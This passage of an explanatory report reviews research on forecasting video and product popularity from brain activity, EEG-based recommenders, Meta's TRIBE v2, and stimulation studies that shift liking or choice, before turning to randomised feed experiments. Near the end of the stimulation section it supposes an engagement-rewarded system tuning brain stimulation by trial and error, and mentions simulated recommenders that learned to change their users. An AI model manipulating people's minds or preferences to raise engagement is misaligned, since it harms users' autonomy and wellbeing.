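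Activity in the nucleus accumbens correlated moderately with views per day (0.46), but the estimate is imprecise. With only 32 videos, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.70. The participants' own choices and ratings explained almost none of the variation in views, whereas activity in the four brain regions together explained 28 percent. But for the share of each video watched, the participants' viewing time explained 35 percent of the variation, compared with 16 percent for brain activity. Behaviour, ratings and brain activity combined explained 51 percent, so the scans added some explanatory power.

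Some of the apparent advantage of brain data in forecasting views may come from measuring people at a better moment. Participants made their choices from thumbnails and captions, but the brain measurements used in this comparison came from the opening of the video itself. Brain activity recorded while people looked at the thumbnails did not forecast either YouTube figure.

The YouTube figures also dated from before the scans, so the study forecast other people's behaviour but not future behaviour. An earlier experiment forecast other people's future behaviour. Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (*When Brain Beats Behavior*, 2017) scanned 30 people while they decided whether to give money to projects on a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to weigh up value, predicted each person's own decisions. Only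 activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would reach their funding targets weeks later.

### Whether the forecasts hold for other populations

It seems odd that a person's brain activity could forecast a market better than the choice it leads to. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, explain it by dividing the value of an item into two parts:

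value to one person = value shared across people + value particular to that person

A person's choice reflects both tastes shared with other people and tastes particular to that person. If the people in a laboratory have unusual tastes, their choices will be a poor guide to everyone else's. A signal that reflected mainly shared tastes would be a better guide, and the researchers think early activity in the nucleus accumbens is such a signal. In their data, this activity was more similar across people than activity in the medial prefrontal cortex.

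To test the idea, the researchers reused the scans from the crowdfunding and video experiments and recruited two new groups online. One group of 2,956 people chose between pairs of crowdfunding projects. The other group, of 992 people, watched the first 15 seconds of each video and said whether they would continue. The table shows how much of the variation between items each kind of laboratory data explained, along with the earlier YouTube results.

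| What the data forecast | Laboratory behaviour | Brain activity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube views per day (Tong and colleagues) | 0% | 28% | 23% |
| Share of video watched on YouTube (Tong and colleagues) | 35% | 16% | 51% |
| Online group's choice of projects (Genevsky and colleagues) | 10% | 25% | 31% |
| Online group's choice of videos (Genevsky and colleagues) | 0.5% | 22% | 23% |

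The YouTube percentages are corrected for the number of measures in each model, so adding a measure can lower the percentage. The combined YouTube models also include ratings.

The researchers then divided each online group into quarters according to how closely people resembled the laboratory participants in age, education, employment and other characteristics. In the crowdfunding experiment, laboratory choices explained 19 percent of the variation among the most similar people but only 8 percent among the least similar. Activity in the nucleus accumbens explained 21 percent among the most similar and 23 percent among the least similar, so its forecasts did not weaken as the populations diverged.

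The video experiment supports this less clearly than the paper suggests. Laboratory choices explained less than 1 percent of the variation even among the most similar people, so the experiment could not show a useful forecast failing among less similar people. The study also reused brain data from the earlier experiments, so it is not an independent replication. The online groups were only a rough substitute for real markets, since their preferences correlated at just 0.12 with the original results on the crowdfunding site and 0.24 with those on YouTube.

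Genevsky told PsyPost that brain imaging is "not a silver bullet" and that the findings apply mainly to decisions involving emotional reactions (Dolan, 2025, *Neuroforecasting*). Decisions about short videos fit that description fairly well.

Even so, these researchers compared brain activity with the choices of a few dozen people, while a large video platform has records of what millions of people watched. Brain data would be most useful for items that nobody has seen yet. A study of 56 grocery products in a German chain is consistent with this. Dolan (2026), in *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?*, reports that scans of 44 people improved sales forecasts by 18 percent over a model based on market data such as price and promotions, and did better than a survey of 1,451 customers. The survey was better than the scans at forecasting which products store managers would stock.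 According to the abstract of *Does fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers*, the scans helped particularly with more innovative products, for which past sales are presumably a weaker guide.

All these studies tested how well brain activity forecast views, funding or sales. If Ruth's app used such a signal, it might identify a popular dog rescue video before anyone had clicked on it, but the signal would not show whether she would rather have watched the guitar lesson.

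### Recommendations from EEG

Electrodes on the scalp cannot isolate activity in the nucleus accumbens, but they can detect a brief rise in voltage after someone sees something they were looking for or find interesting. *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals* (Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2021) used this response to make recommendations.

Researchers recorded EEG from 31 people through 32 electrodes while showing them 240 computer-generated faces, two per second. Participants made a mental note of each face they found attractive, then clicked on those faces in a grid. Each person went through the full set in three rounds, so each face received a score from 0 to 3 for each person. Faces with higher scores produced a larger voltage towards the back of the head, most clearly between 350 and 500 milliseconds after they appeared.

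The recommendation system first used a classifier, trained on one person's brain responses and clicks, to estimate that person's scores from further brain responses. To simulate recommending a face that the person had not yet seen, the researchers then deleted some of the estimates and filled the gaps by collaborative filtering, a common technique that predicts one person's tastes from other people's.

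Random guesses had a typical error of 0.53. The better of two classifiers reduced this to 0.35 and beat chance for 28 of the 31 participants. After collaborative filtering, the best system had an error of 0.29. Davis and colleagues report that the systems did nearly as well with brain responses as with the participants' actual clicks.

The experiment treated clicks as the correct answers, so it could show at best that brain responses match clicks, not that they are better. Each classifier also had to be trained on a person's clicks before it could interpret that person's EEG. Once trained, such a system could estimate how someone felt about items they saw but never rated, which would be useful for a feed.

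The task probably made the signal easier to read. Davis and colleagues note that mentally counting items strengthens this kind of response, and their participants were doing something very similar. Ruth does not count the clips she likes, so her response may be weaker. The researchers still warned that companies or governments could use brain data to influence political opinions through selective exposure, or to target people whose responses suggest that they are prone to addiction.

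### When the brain and the answer disagree

A second paper, *Contradicted by the Brain* (Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo, 2022), appears to use the same recordings but comes closer to testing whether brain signals reveal something that people do not report. For each participant, the researchers kept only the faces that the person had never selected as attractive. They then tested whether a classifier could use the person's brain responses to distinguish the faces that the group as a whole ranked in its top third from those it ranked in its bottom third.

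The researchers had to leave out six people who had no suitable faces to compare. The classifier did better than chance for 13 of the remaining 25. Its average AUC across all 25 was 0.60, which means that, given one response to a popular face and one to an unpopular face, it would rank the popular one higher about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Davis and colleagues say that this calls into question the reliability of people's stated preferences, but acknowledge that the cause is unclear. Some participants may have found a face attractive but decided not to select it, perhaps because it was "not my type". Others may have recognised that most people would like the face, which would be a belief about other people's tastes rather than a hidden preference of their own.

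A simpler possible explanation is that the classifiers were detecting the brain's response to apparent age, since they were less likely to treat older-looking faces as popular. Each face also appeared six times, and the researchers tested the classifiers by holding back one response at a time. The classifiers may therefore have learned from the same person's other responses to the same face.

Even if the effect is real, a feed should not assume that brain signals are more reliable than a person's stated choice. Suppose Ruth presses "not interested" on a clip of a street prank, but her EEG response to it resembles most people's. She may have noticed that it was the sort of thing people watch, or she may enjoy pranks and wish she didn't. An app that overrode her answer would ignore the only direct evidence it had about her meta-preference.

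### Predicting a scan instead of taking one

Scanning even a few dozen people is slow and expensive. In March 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts, without a scan, how the brain will respond to a video, sound or text. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* calls it a "predictive foundation model".

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it works. Three existing AI models convert the pictures, sounds and words in a clip into lists of numbers. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, combines the three lists and takes account of what came earlier in the clip. A final layer converts the result into predicted fMRI activity at thousands of points in the brain. Without further training, the prediction is for an average person and not for any particular viewer.

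The project drew on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* reports that Meta trained the model on all 720, but the paper lists 25 people for training and 695 for testing. In the test data with the clearest signals, the predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. A typical participant's own scan correlated about half as strongly, partly because individual scans are so noisy. Predictions for deep brain regions were two to three times less accurate than those for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. To predict one person's responses better, the researchers had to retrain the model on up to an hour of that person's scans.

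The model also treats the brain as a passive observer, predicting its response to a clip but not whether the person will keep watching, click or buy something. Meta proposes using the model to plan neuroscience experiments, build more brain-like AI and eventually diagnose brain diseases.

The Keyword, a marketing newsletter, soon suggested that advertisers could also use the model to compare two versions of an advertisement before showing either to the public. *Ad Brain Scorer*, an online tool, converts the model's predictions into seven "brain scores" for an advertisement. Its "Emotional Engagement" score draws on several regions, including the insula. Yet in the study by Tong and colleagues, people whose anterior insula was more active at the start of a video watched less of it. High predicted activity there might mean that an advertisement is putting people off.

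Some of the promotion claimed more than the technology can do. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* describes social media posts promising to reveal whether an audience's brain will ignore a video "in 0.3 seconds". The blood-oxygen response that TRIBE v2 predicts peaks about five seconds after an image appears. Documentation from the Brain Encoding Response Generator, a software package that includes the model, warns against matching each second of its output to the same second of a clip.

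Use of the model seems to have been limited, at least at first. Hollow Labs' *TRIBE v2*, a blog post written about a month after the release, found only a few experimental tools and no adoption at scale. The model's licence also prohibits commercial use. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists built an AI called "Concept2Brain" that simulates human brain waves* that researchers have since built a similar tool for EEG, which simulates brain waves from pictures or text.

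### The replay test

In July 2026, Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether predicted brain activity could forecast what people do. They ran the model on the first 60 seconds of 48 YouTube videos. For each second, they calculated a single number for how strongly the clip should drive the whole cortex:

drive = √(average of the squared predicted activity across all 20,484 points on the cortex)

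They compared this with YouTube's "most replayed" graph, which shows which parts of a video viewers return to most often.

Both lines tend to follow a pattern over time whatever the video contains. For example, viewers often replay openings, and predicted brain activity often declines as a clip goes on. Sahu and Pandey therefore removed the part of each line that a smooth curve through time could explain, and correlated what was left. The average partial correlation was 0.058, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.04 to 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The partial correlation for the soundtrack's loudness was almost as high, at 0.040.

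The researchers also tried more flexible methods. A model trained to predict replays from the full pattern of cortical activity reached a correlation of 0.47, but so did a model that ignored the brain predictions and used only the average replay pattern of the other videos. With a stricter correction for timing, the first model's correlation fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched unrelated videos just as well as the right ones. A company that skipped these checks could easily mistake a correlation like the original 0.47 for evidence that its brain scores worked.

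Sahu and Pandey's paper is unclear about which version of TRIBE they tested. They describe it as the winner of a 2025 competition, which was the earlier version, but the file they name is TRIBE v2. Their figure of 20,484 points also matches the description of TRIBE v2 in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026), whereas the earlier version predicted activity at only 1,000 points. The result therefore probably applies to TRIBE v2, the model that marketers have adopted.

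The test is fairly good evidence against using the model to pick out the moments in a popular video that people will replay. For the overall measure, a correlation above about 0.14 is unlikely, though a smaller one is still possible. Sahu and Pandey also found nothing reliable when they looked at separate brain networks or at how similar four people's predicted responses were.

The study provides much weaker evidence about whether the model could identify popular videos. Predicted activity had no significant relationship with total views or likes, but every video in the sample had at least 80,000 views. A fair test would include videos that few people watched. Replays are also an odd measure of interest, since people may go back because they missed something.

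The result is also compatible with the neuroforecasting studies, which used measured brain activity. Their most successful forecasts came from the nucleus accumbens, which lies beneath the cortex and is missing from the predicted activity that Sahu and Pandey tested. Sahu and Pandey suggest that averaging across people may also have removed useful information. That could matter for forecasting particular moments, but it is a less convincing explanation for the failure to forecast overall popularity, because Genevsky and colleagues found that it was the shared part of people's responses that forecast group choices.

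### From a scanner to a headset, and from a group to one person

A consumer headset cannot simply replace the scanner in these experiments. Most neuroforecasting studies have used fMRI because it can detect activity deep in the brain, according to *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements*, one of the few to use EEG. The face experiments also used EEG, but with electrodes across the whole head. The clearest signals came from the midline, at the front and towards the back, and headphones with sensors around the ears cover neither area.

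Those experiments also relied on knowing exactly when each face appeared. A video changes continuously, so there is no single moment at which to look for a response. Researchers can instead measure how closely the EEG signals of different viewers rise and fall together. *Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception* reports that, among 20 people who watched the same ten videos, greater similarity went with greater engagement. A platform with many headset users could do the same for every popular clip. It would learn which clips held people's attention in general, but not what any one viewer wanted.

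Reading one person is harder because there is less data to average. If the noise in each person's signal is independent, averaging the signals of 36 people reduces it to a sixth. Ruth can see a clip for the first time only once, so her app would have to combine her responses to many similar clips. That might reveal that she likes animal videos without showing what she thought of a particular one.

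In *Predicting Premature Video Skipping and Viewer Interest from EEG Recordings*, Libert and Van Hulle (2019) tried to predict from an individual's EEG whether that person would skip a film trailer. A feed can usually record the same information a few seconds later, from whether the person skips.

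## Experiments and patient reports on writing: stimulation that alters liking and choice

The experiments described so far only recorded brain activity. In others, researchers changed it with feedback, ultrasound, light or electric current, then looked for changes in what people or animals liked, learned or did. It matters which of these changed, because a device can make someone look left more often without changing what they want.

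### Training people to like a face

Decoded neurofeedback rewards people whenever their brain activity matches a target pattern, without telling them what the pattern represents. It writes to the brain through feedback, without sending in current or sound. *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2016) described using it to change how much people liked particular faces.

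The procedure took five days. On the first day, each participant rated 400 pictures of faces on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers then picked 30 faces that the participant had rated as neutral, 15 for training and 15 for comparison.

On the second day, participants rated faces again in an fMRI scanner. The researchers used these scans to build a decoder for each person, a formula that estimates the person's rating from activity in the cingulate cortex, a strip of tissue on the inner side of each half of the brain. It has this form:

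estimated rating = constant + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is the activity at one small point in the region, and each w is a weight calculated from that person's scans. The target is a particular mixture of high and low activity across many points, so the estimated rating can change while the region's average activity stays the same.

Participants trained on the other three days. On each trial, they saw one of the 15 training faces and then tried to "somehow" regulate their brain activity to enlarge a green disc, which appeared at the end of the trial. The larger the disc was on average, the more money they earned. For 12 people, the disc grew when the decoder's estimate rose, and for another 12 it grew when the estimate fell. The researchers gave both groups the same instructions and told no participant what the disc measured.

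About 20 minutes after the last session, participants rated the faces again. The first group's ratings of the training faces had risen by about 0.6 points and the second group's had fallen by slightly less, according to Brown University's *With MRI technique, brain scientists induce feelings about faces* (2016). Neither group's ratings of the comparison faces changed significantly. A control group of six people saw the same pictures without the feedback, and their ratings did not change significantly either, so familiarity with the faces is unlikely to explain the shifts.

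The two groups earned about the same amount of money while looking at the faces. Earning money might have made the faces more appealing, but it would not explain why one group came to like them less. People whose brain activity shifted further also changed their ratings more. The correlation was 0.78 across both groups, and 0.57 after the researchers removed the difference between the groups.

None of the participants worked out what the disc measured. Even after the researchers explained the experiment, participants guessed which group they had been in no better than chance.

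This study came closer to changing a preference than any other laboratory study in this section. The shift was small, about a fifteenth of the scale's range, and it applied to faces that people had no strong feelings about. The researchers measured liking, not choice, and only on the day training ended, so the experiment does not show whether the change lasted.

### Whether the result holds up

The same team had already used the technique to link a colour to a pattern so strongly that volunteers saw the colour when it was not there. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* brings together five such studies, including the one on faces. Others aimed to reduce learned fears or change people's confidence in what they had seen. The five studies involved just over 60 people and more than 200 hours of training in a scanner. The paper reports that only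 a few research groups have been able to run these experiments and that the mechanism "remains rather elusive".

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the face experiment. A replication would be valuable because each group had only 12 people, and especially because the researchers disclose that they are inventors on patents related to the method. The original design's best safeguard is that the two groups trained in opposite directions under the same instructions, so any general effect of lying in a scanner and trying hard should have moved both groups the same way.

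Clinical trials of neurofeedback give some reason for caution. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of neurofeedback training efficacy and neural mechanisms* combined two trials that compared fMRI neurofeedback with sham feedback in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The average effect was −0.05 (95 percent interval −0.63 to 0.54), so the trials found no benefit but could not rule out a moderate one. Tursic, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic review of fMRI neurofeedback reporting and effects in clinical populations*, found that studies of patients tended to be small and often left out crucial measures. Much of this research trains people to raise or lower a region's overall activity, so it tests decoded neurofeedback only indirectly.

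A feed could in principle use a similar loop, showing an item, reading the response and rewarding the target response. Ruth's headphones could not run this version because it needs a scanner and a decoder trained on her brain. The researchers told Brown University that training over weeks instead of days might have stronger effects. They also acknowledged that others could misuse the technique for a kind of brainwashing, and said it might be good if its effects were limited.

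### Ultrasound and learning from reward

Focused ultrasound can change brain activity directly, without surgery. A device on the head sends sound waves through the skull that meet at a chosen point, which can be much deeper than scalp electrodes can precisely target. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity*, Yaakub, Eraifej and colleagues (2025) aimed it at the nucleus accumbens, the region whose activity had forecast the popularity of videos.

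Their 26 healthy volunteers each came for three sessions, at least a week apart and in varying order. In one they received 80 seconds of ultrasound to the left nucleus accumbens, in another the ultrasound targeted part of the cingulate cortex, and in the third they heard only an imitation of the device's sound. They then played a game in the scanner for about an hour. On each turn they chose between two symbols and saw a tick for a reward or a cross for none. One symbol brought a reward more often than the others, but which one changed after every 25 turns.

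A common model of this kind of learning assumes that people keep a running estimate, V, of how good each symbol is and update it after each result:

new V = old V + α × (reward − old V)

The learning rate, α, determines how far a single result moves the estimate. In an invented example, someone values a symbol at 0.5 and then wins, which counts as a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.3 the estimate rises to 0.65, and with a rate of 0.5 it rises to 0.75. The researchers found that a model with separate learning rates for wins and losses fitted people's choices better than a model with only one.

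After ultrasound to the nucleus accumbens, the learning rate for wins was higher than in the other two sessions, while the rate for losses did not change. People were more likely to stay with a symbol that had just won. The effect was clearest about half an hour after the ultrasound. It helped them settle on the best symbol, but also made them repeat a poor choice after a lucky win, even when the best symbol was available.

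The ultrasound therefore changed how strongly people responded to rewards in general. It did not make anyone like a particular symbol, and a symbol's appeal still depended on the rewards it had brought. Such a change could still be useful for a feed, since a person who learns faster from wins might return sooner to whatever had just pleased them.

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. In *Non-invasive suppression of the human nucleus accumbens (NAc) with transcranial focused ultrasound*, a pilot study of ten people, Peng, Connolly and colleagues (2024) used different ultrasound settings on the same region and found signs of reduced activity. That result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only five of the ten received real ultrasound. None of them reported an altered mental state or a loss of pleasure.

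Neither experiment used anything like a consumer device. Yaakub and colleagues had to plan each person's treatment from a brain scan, because skulls differ in how they bend and absorb sound.

### Ultrasound and the direction of a glance

Farboud, Kop and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid modulation of choice behavior by ultrasound*, studied a simpler kind of choice. Their 35 participants looked at the centre of a screen while two targets appeared, one on each side, up to a fifth of a second apart. They had to look as quickly as possible at whichever appeared first. They gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one. During some trials, the researchers applied half a second of ultrasound to the left or right frontal eye field, a region near the front of the brain that helps direct eye movements.

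Each side of the brain controls glances towards the opposite side. The odds of a glance to the right were 13 percent higher with ultrasound on the left side of the brain than with ultrasound on the right. Someone who looked right half the time with ultrasound on the right would do so about 53 percent of the time with it on the left. Ultrasound over the brain area that controls the hands had no significant effect.

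The bias appeared mainly when the targets came so close together in time that people often got the order wrong. The researchers had expected this, because ultrasound at such low intensity nudges activity already under way and should not override a clear signal. Stimulating the left frontal eye field had a stronger effect on people who had less GABA, a chemical that dampens brain activity, in that region.

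The stimulation in this experiment changed participants' movements. They had no reason to prefer the right-hand target, and nothing suggests that they came to like it. The result suggests that weak stimulation is most likely to change a decision when the options are already closely matched.

### Two neurons in a mouse

The most precise control of behaviour has been shown in animals. *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues, 2019) came from the laboratory of Rafael Yuste, who later co-wrote the review of consumer neurotechnology companies' privacy policies. The researchers used mice whose neurons gave off light when active and could be switched on with a laser. Through a thinned patch of skull, they could see individual cells in the visual cortex and choose which to activate.

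The thirsty mice learned to lick for water when they saw stripes moving in one direction (the "go" stripes) and not to lick when the stripes moved at right angles to that direction. In trained mice, the "go" stripes reliably activated a group of about 14 of the observed neurons. The researchers used a statistical model to find neurons in the group that could activate all the rest.

They then tested whether the group influenced behaviour. When they activated 6 to 13 other neurons while the "go" stripes were on the screen, the group's response broke down and the mice's score fell from about 82 to 67 percent. They then made the stripes fainter, so that the mice made more mistakes. Activating just two of the trigger neurons restored the whole group's response and improved performance. Finally, they activated two trigger neurons with no stripes on the screen. The mice licked as if they had seen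 the "go" signal, provided that the whole group responded.

The laser did not implant a desire, because the mice already wanted water and days of training had taught them when to lick for it. The researchers interpret the group of neurons as the brain's representation of the stripes. If they are right, the laser produced something like a perception of the stripes, and the mice licked because they were thirsty and had been trained to respond to it.

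Using this method in people would require making their neurons sensitive to light and giving a laser access to the brain. In the Columbia Data Science Institute's *In New Study, DSI Researchers Controlled Behavior in a Mouse's Brain*, Carrillo-Reid said its use as a treatment was still far off. Even in animals, light meant for one neuron can also activate its neighbours. *Fast photostimulus optimization for holographic control of neural ensemble activity in vivo* (Triplett, Bäumler and colleagues, 2025) presents software to reduce this persistent problem.

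### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

Patients with deep brain stimulators live with stimulation for years, so they can show changes that a laboratory session cannot. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) reports a striking change in taste. The patient, Mr B., was 59 and had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens on both sides.

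Within six months of treatment, his score on a standard scale of obsessive-compulsive symptoms fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

Mr B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years, without tiring of it. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

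The return of his old taste is the best evidence that stimulation was responsible, since neither ageing nor a chance discovery on the radio would explain that return. However, the interruptions were accidental, and the report does not give their number or duration. Nobody switched the device on and off without his knowledge to see what he would play. A flat battery would presumably also have affected his mood and confidence, so the interruptions cannot show whether stimulation acted directly on his musical taste.

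Mantione and colleagues consider whether the nucleus accumbens itself encodes musical preferences, or whether stimulation changed how it works with other regions that process rhythm and tone. They doubt that the music was a new compulsion, because Mr B. enjoyed it and felt no distress when he could not listen. They give more weight to the idea that the music suited his new self-image. Listening made him feel like the hero of a film, and he said that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS".

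By the definition used here, Mr B.'s preference changed, at least while the current was on. It is less clear whether a taste that disappears when the battery runs out is really his own. The electrodes may have made him unusually ready to be moved by music, but nobody chose Johnny Cash for him. He happened to hear the song on the radio.

### Personality in Parkinson's disease

Larger patient studies have examined personality rather than particular tastes. In *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015) followed 40 people with advanced Parkinson's disease who received electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the brain that helps control movement. The patients completed personality questionnaires before surgery and after three months of stimulation, and some of their relatives also rated them.

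A follow-up study, *Impulsivity in Parkinson's disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation* (Pham, Skogseid and colleagues, 2021), checked whether the changes lasted a year. The table shows the measures that changed in the first study and the patients' own ratings of how much they thought before acting. A lower p-value is stronger evidence that a change was not due to chance.

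| Measure | After three months | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence, rated by patients | Fell (p = 0.006) | Fell (p < 0.01) |
| Self-transcendence, rated by patients | Fell (p = 0.024) | No significant change (p = 0.24) |
| Acting without forethought, rated by relatives | Rose (p = 0.027) | No significant change (p = 0.09) |
| Acting without forethought, rated by patients | No significant change | No significant change (p = 0.38) |

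Persistence is the tendency to keep going despite frustration. Self-transcendence covers spirituality and a feeling of connection to something larger than oneself.

The results for relatives come from only 17 families in each study, and the persistence scores from 31 patients in the first study and 47 in the second. The first study also tested 17 scores for change without correcting for the number of tests. At a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce about one significant result among 17. A strict correction would lower the threshold to about 0.003, and none of the three changes would then be significant. The fall in persistence is more convincing than the other changes because it was still present after a year. However, the two studies came from the same hospital and probably shared patients.

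None of these scores measures a preference for one thing over another. If Ruth's persistence fell, she might give up on the guitar sooner without wanting to play it any less. But a trait like persistence affects many choices at once, and the person may not notice that it has changed. After three months, relatives reported more impulsive behaviour, but patients did not.

### Stimulation, medication, disease or recovery

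After surgery, patients in the first study roughly halved their dose of Parkinson's drugs, and the number taking dopamine agonists, which mimic the brain chemical dopamine, fell from 37 to 18. These drugs can cause compulsive gambling and other impulsive behaviour, so cutting them should make people less impulsive. Pham and colleagues therefore attribute the increase in impulsivity mainly to stimulation.

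The argument is weaker for persistence. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* that patients who reduce these drugs after surgery may become more apathetic, which could also make them give up more easily. In the one-year follow-up, patients who had cut their medication most did not show a significantly larger fall in persistence, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest link.

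The disease itself is another possible cause. In a 2019 contribution to the dispute, *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams*, Kubu and colleagues stress that Parkinson's disease damages brain regions involved in emotion, motivation and inhibition, so mood and personality can change without any stimulation. A control group would help separate these effects, but neither of the Pham studies had one. Such a group is hard to assemble because patients ill enough to be a fair comparison would usually qualify for the operation themselves.

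Recovery may also change people. Someone who can move freely again may go out more, return to work and argue with a spouse who had grown used to being in charge. Wilt and colleagues found fairly consistent reports that patients became better able to pursue work, leisure and social life after surgery, but very little evidence of changes in basic personality traits. Two other studies in their review measured persistence, and neither found a change. Most of the studies were small, though, and only one was a randomised trial, so they could have missed modest effects.

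Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, an interview study, a few patients and family members described new impulsiveness, irritability or selfishness. One relative said the patient now cried at films, which he had never done before. Some of these changes faded after a few months, while others remained. Some were exaggerations of traits that had appeared earlier in the disease.

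Switching the current on and off within a single day avoids most of these problems, because the disease, the medication and the patient's way of life have no time to change. Yaakub and colleagues did this with three women who had stimulators in the nucleus accumbens for severe anorexia. Neither the women nor the researchers testing them knew whether the device was on. The women played the same symbol game as the volunteers who received ultrasound. With the current on, they were less likely to stay with a symbol that had just given a reward, and they chose the best symbol less often.

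Three patients are too few to show how common the effect is, but the design makes stimulation the most likely cause. Ultrasound had the opposite effect in healthy volunteers. The researchers suggest that ultrasound at their settings excites the region, while rapid electrical pulses suppress it. The women had also been more sensitive to reward than healthy people before stimulation, which brought them closer to normal. Mr B.'s case complicates this explanation, because pulses in the same region seemed to make music more rewarding for him.

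### The case that stimulation is too coarse

In the blog post *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, neural engineer Kozai (2026) argues that present methods cannot write anything as specific as a thought. Kozai compares the brain to an office building. Normally, people in one office send a request to another, and the reply makes sense because both sides know what it is about. Stimulation is like putting a charge on the wires in the walls. Lights flicker and speakers crackle in every office on the circuit, and nobody can tell what the message was or whom it was for.

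Writing to the brain can be tested on the senses, because people can report what they feel. When researchers stimulate the brain area that represents the hand, one electrode may produce buzzing in a finger, the next tapping and another cold. Researchers cannot tell which without asking the person. In the visual area, each electrode produces a spot of light or darkness, but the spots do not combine into a picture of a face. Kozai estimates that a convincing artificial world would take millions of electrodes, more than a skull could hold without destroying much of the brain.

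If engineers cannot yet write the image of a face into the brain, they are unlikely to be able to write a desire to vote for that person. Such a desire would depend on memories and beliefs that differ from person to person, and nobody has mapped where they are in the brain. Patient reports are consistent with this. Mr B.'s doctors were treating his obsessions and could not have predicted that he would start to like country music.

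Decoded neurofeedback avoids part of the problem because the participant's own brain produces the pattern, without an electrode. But each person needs their own decoder, which can only be as specific as the ratings used to train it. In the face experiment, the decoder represented how much a person liked a face, but not whose face it was.

### Influence without a specific desire

Coarse stimulation might still influence choice, because a device can change someone's mood or response to reward while their surroundings supply the object of desire. Participants learned to like faces shown on a screen, and Mr B was moved by a song played on the radio. A company that controlled both the stimulation and the screen could choose what people saw while their response to reward was unusually strong.

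Dopamine agonists spread through the whole brain and don't target particular behaviours, yet they lead some patients to gamble compulsively, shop too much or binge on food. Deep brain stimulation can also have broad effects. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the treatment's psychological effects by Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), describes patients who became less depressed, more apathetic or briefly hypomanic (abnormally elated and active). Doctors can usually treat hypomania by adjusting the current.

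Some people developing stimulators share this concern. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports interviews with researchers working on closed-loop implants. Thirty percent mentioned unwanted effects on personality or identity. One worried that stimulation could manipulate someone's personality and behaviour "either inadvertently or maliciously".

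But changing a person's general response to reward would not necessarily benefit a feed. If Ruth wore a device that made her learn faster from rewards for an hour, pranks might become more tempting, but so might the guitar. The effect would favour the app only if she spent that hour on it. The ultrasound that changed learning also acted over tens of minutes, too slowly to make one clip more rewarding than the next. The half-second pulses used on the frontal eye fields were fast enough, but they changed glances rather than the response to reward.

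A better mood could reduce engagement, since someone who feels well may put the phone down and go out. The drugs that make some patients gamble make others overeat, and have neither effect on most. A company that wanted more viewing could not rely on any particular stimulation setting to produce it.

Software could still search by trial and error for a setting that worked, without understanding why it did, just as the simulated recommenders found ways to change their users. Doctors already tune implants partly this way, changing the voltage or the timing of the pulses and watching how the patient responds. Mr B. went through weeks of this before his anxiety eased. His doctors were trying to relieve his symptoms, but a system rewarded for engagement would keep whichever setting held his attention longest.

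## Randomised experiments on social media feeds

Researchers have randomly assigned tens of thousands of people to different rankings of ordinary social media feeds and then asked about their political views. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so the feed is the most likely cause of any later difference between them. These experiments test on real people the simulations' assumption that the choice and order of items in a feed can change its users.

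### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one of them, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting users from the default ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, fewer uvincivil posts. Yet over three months they did not change significantly in their political knowledge, their positions on issues or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

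A second experiment kept the ranked feed but changed how it ranked posts. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. Such posts fell from 54 to 36 percent of what these users saw. More of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning than from sources on the other side.

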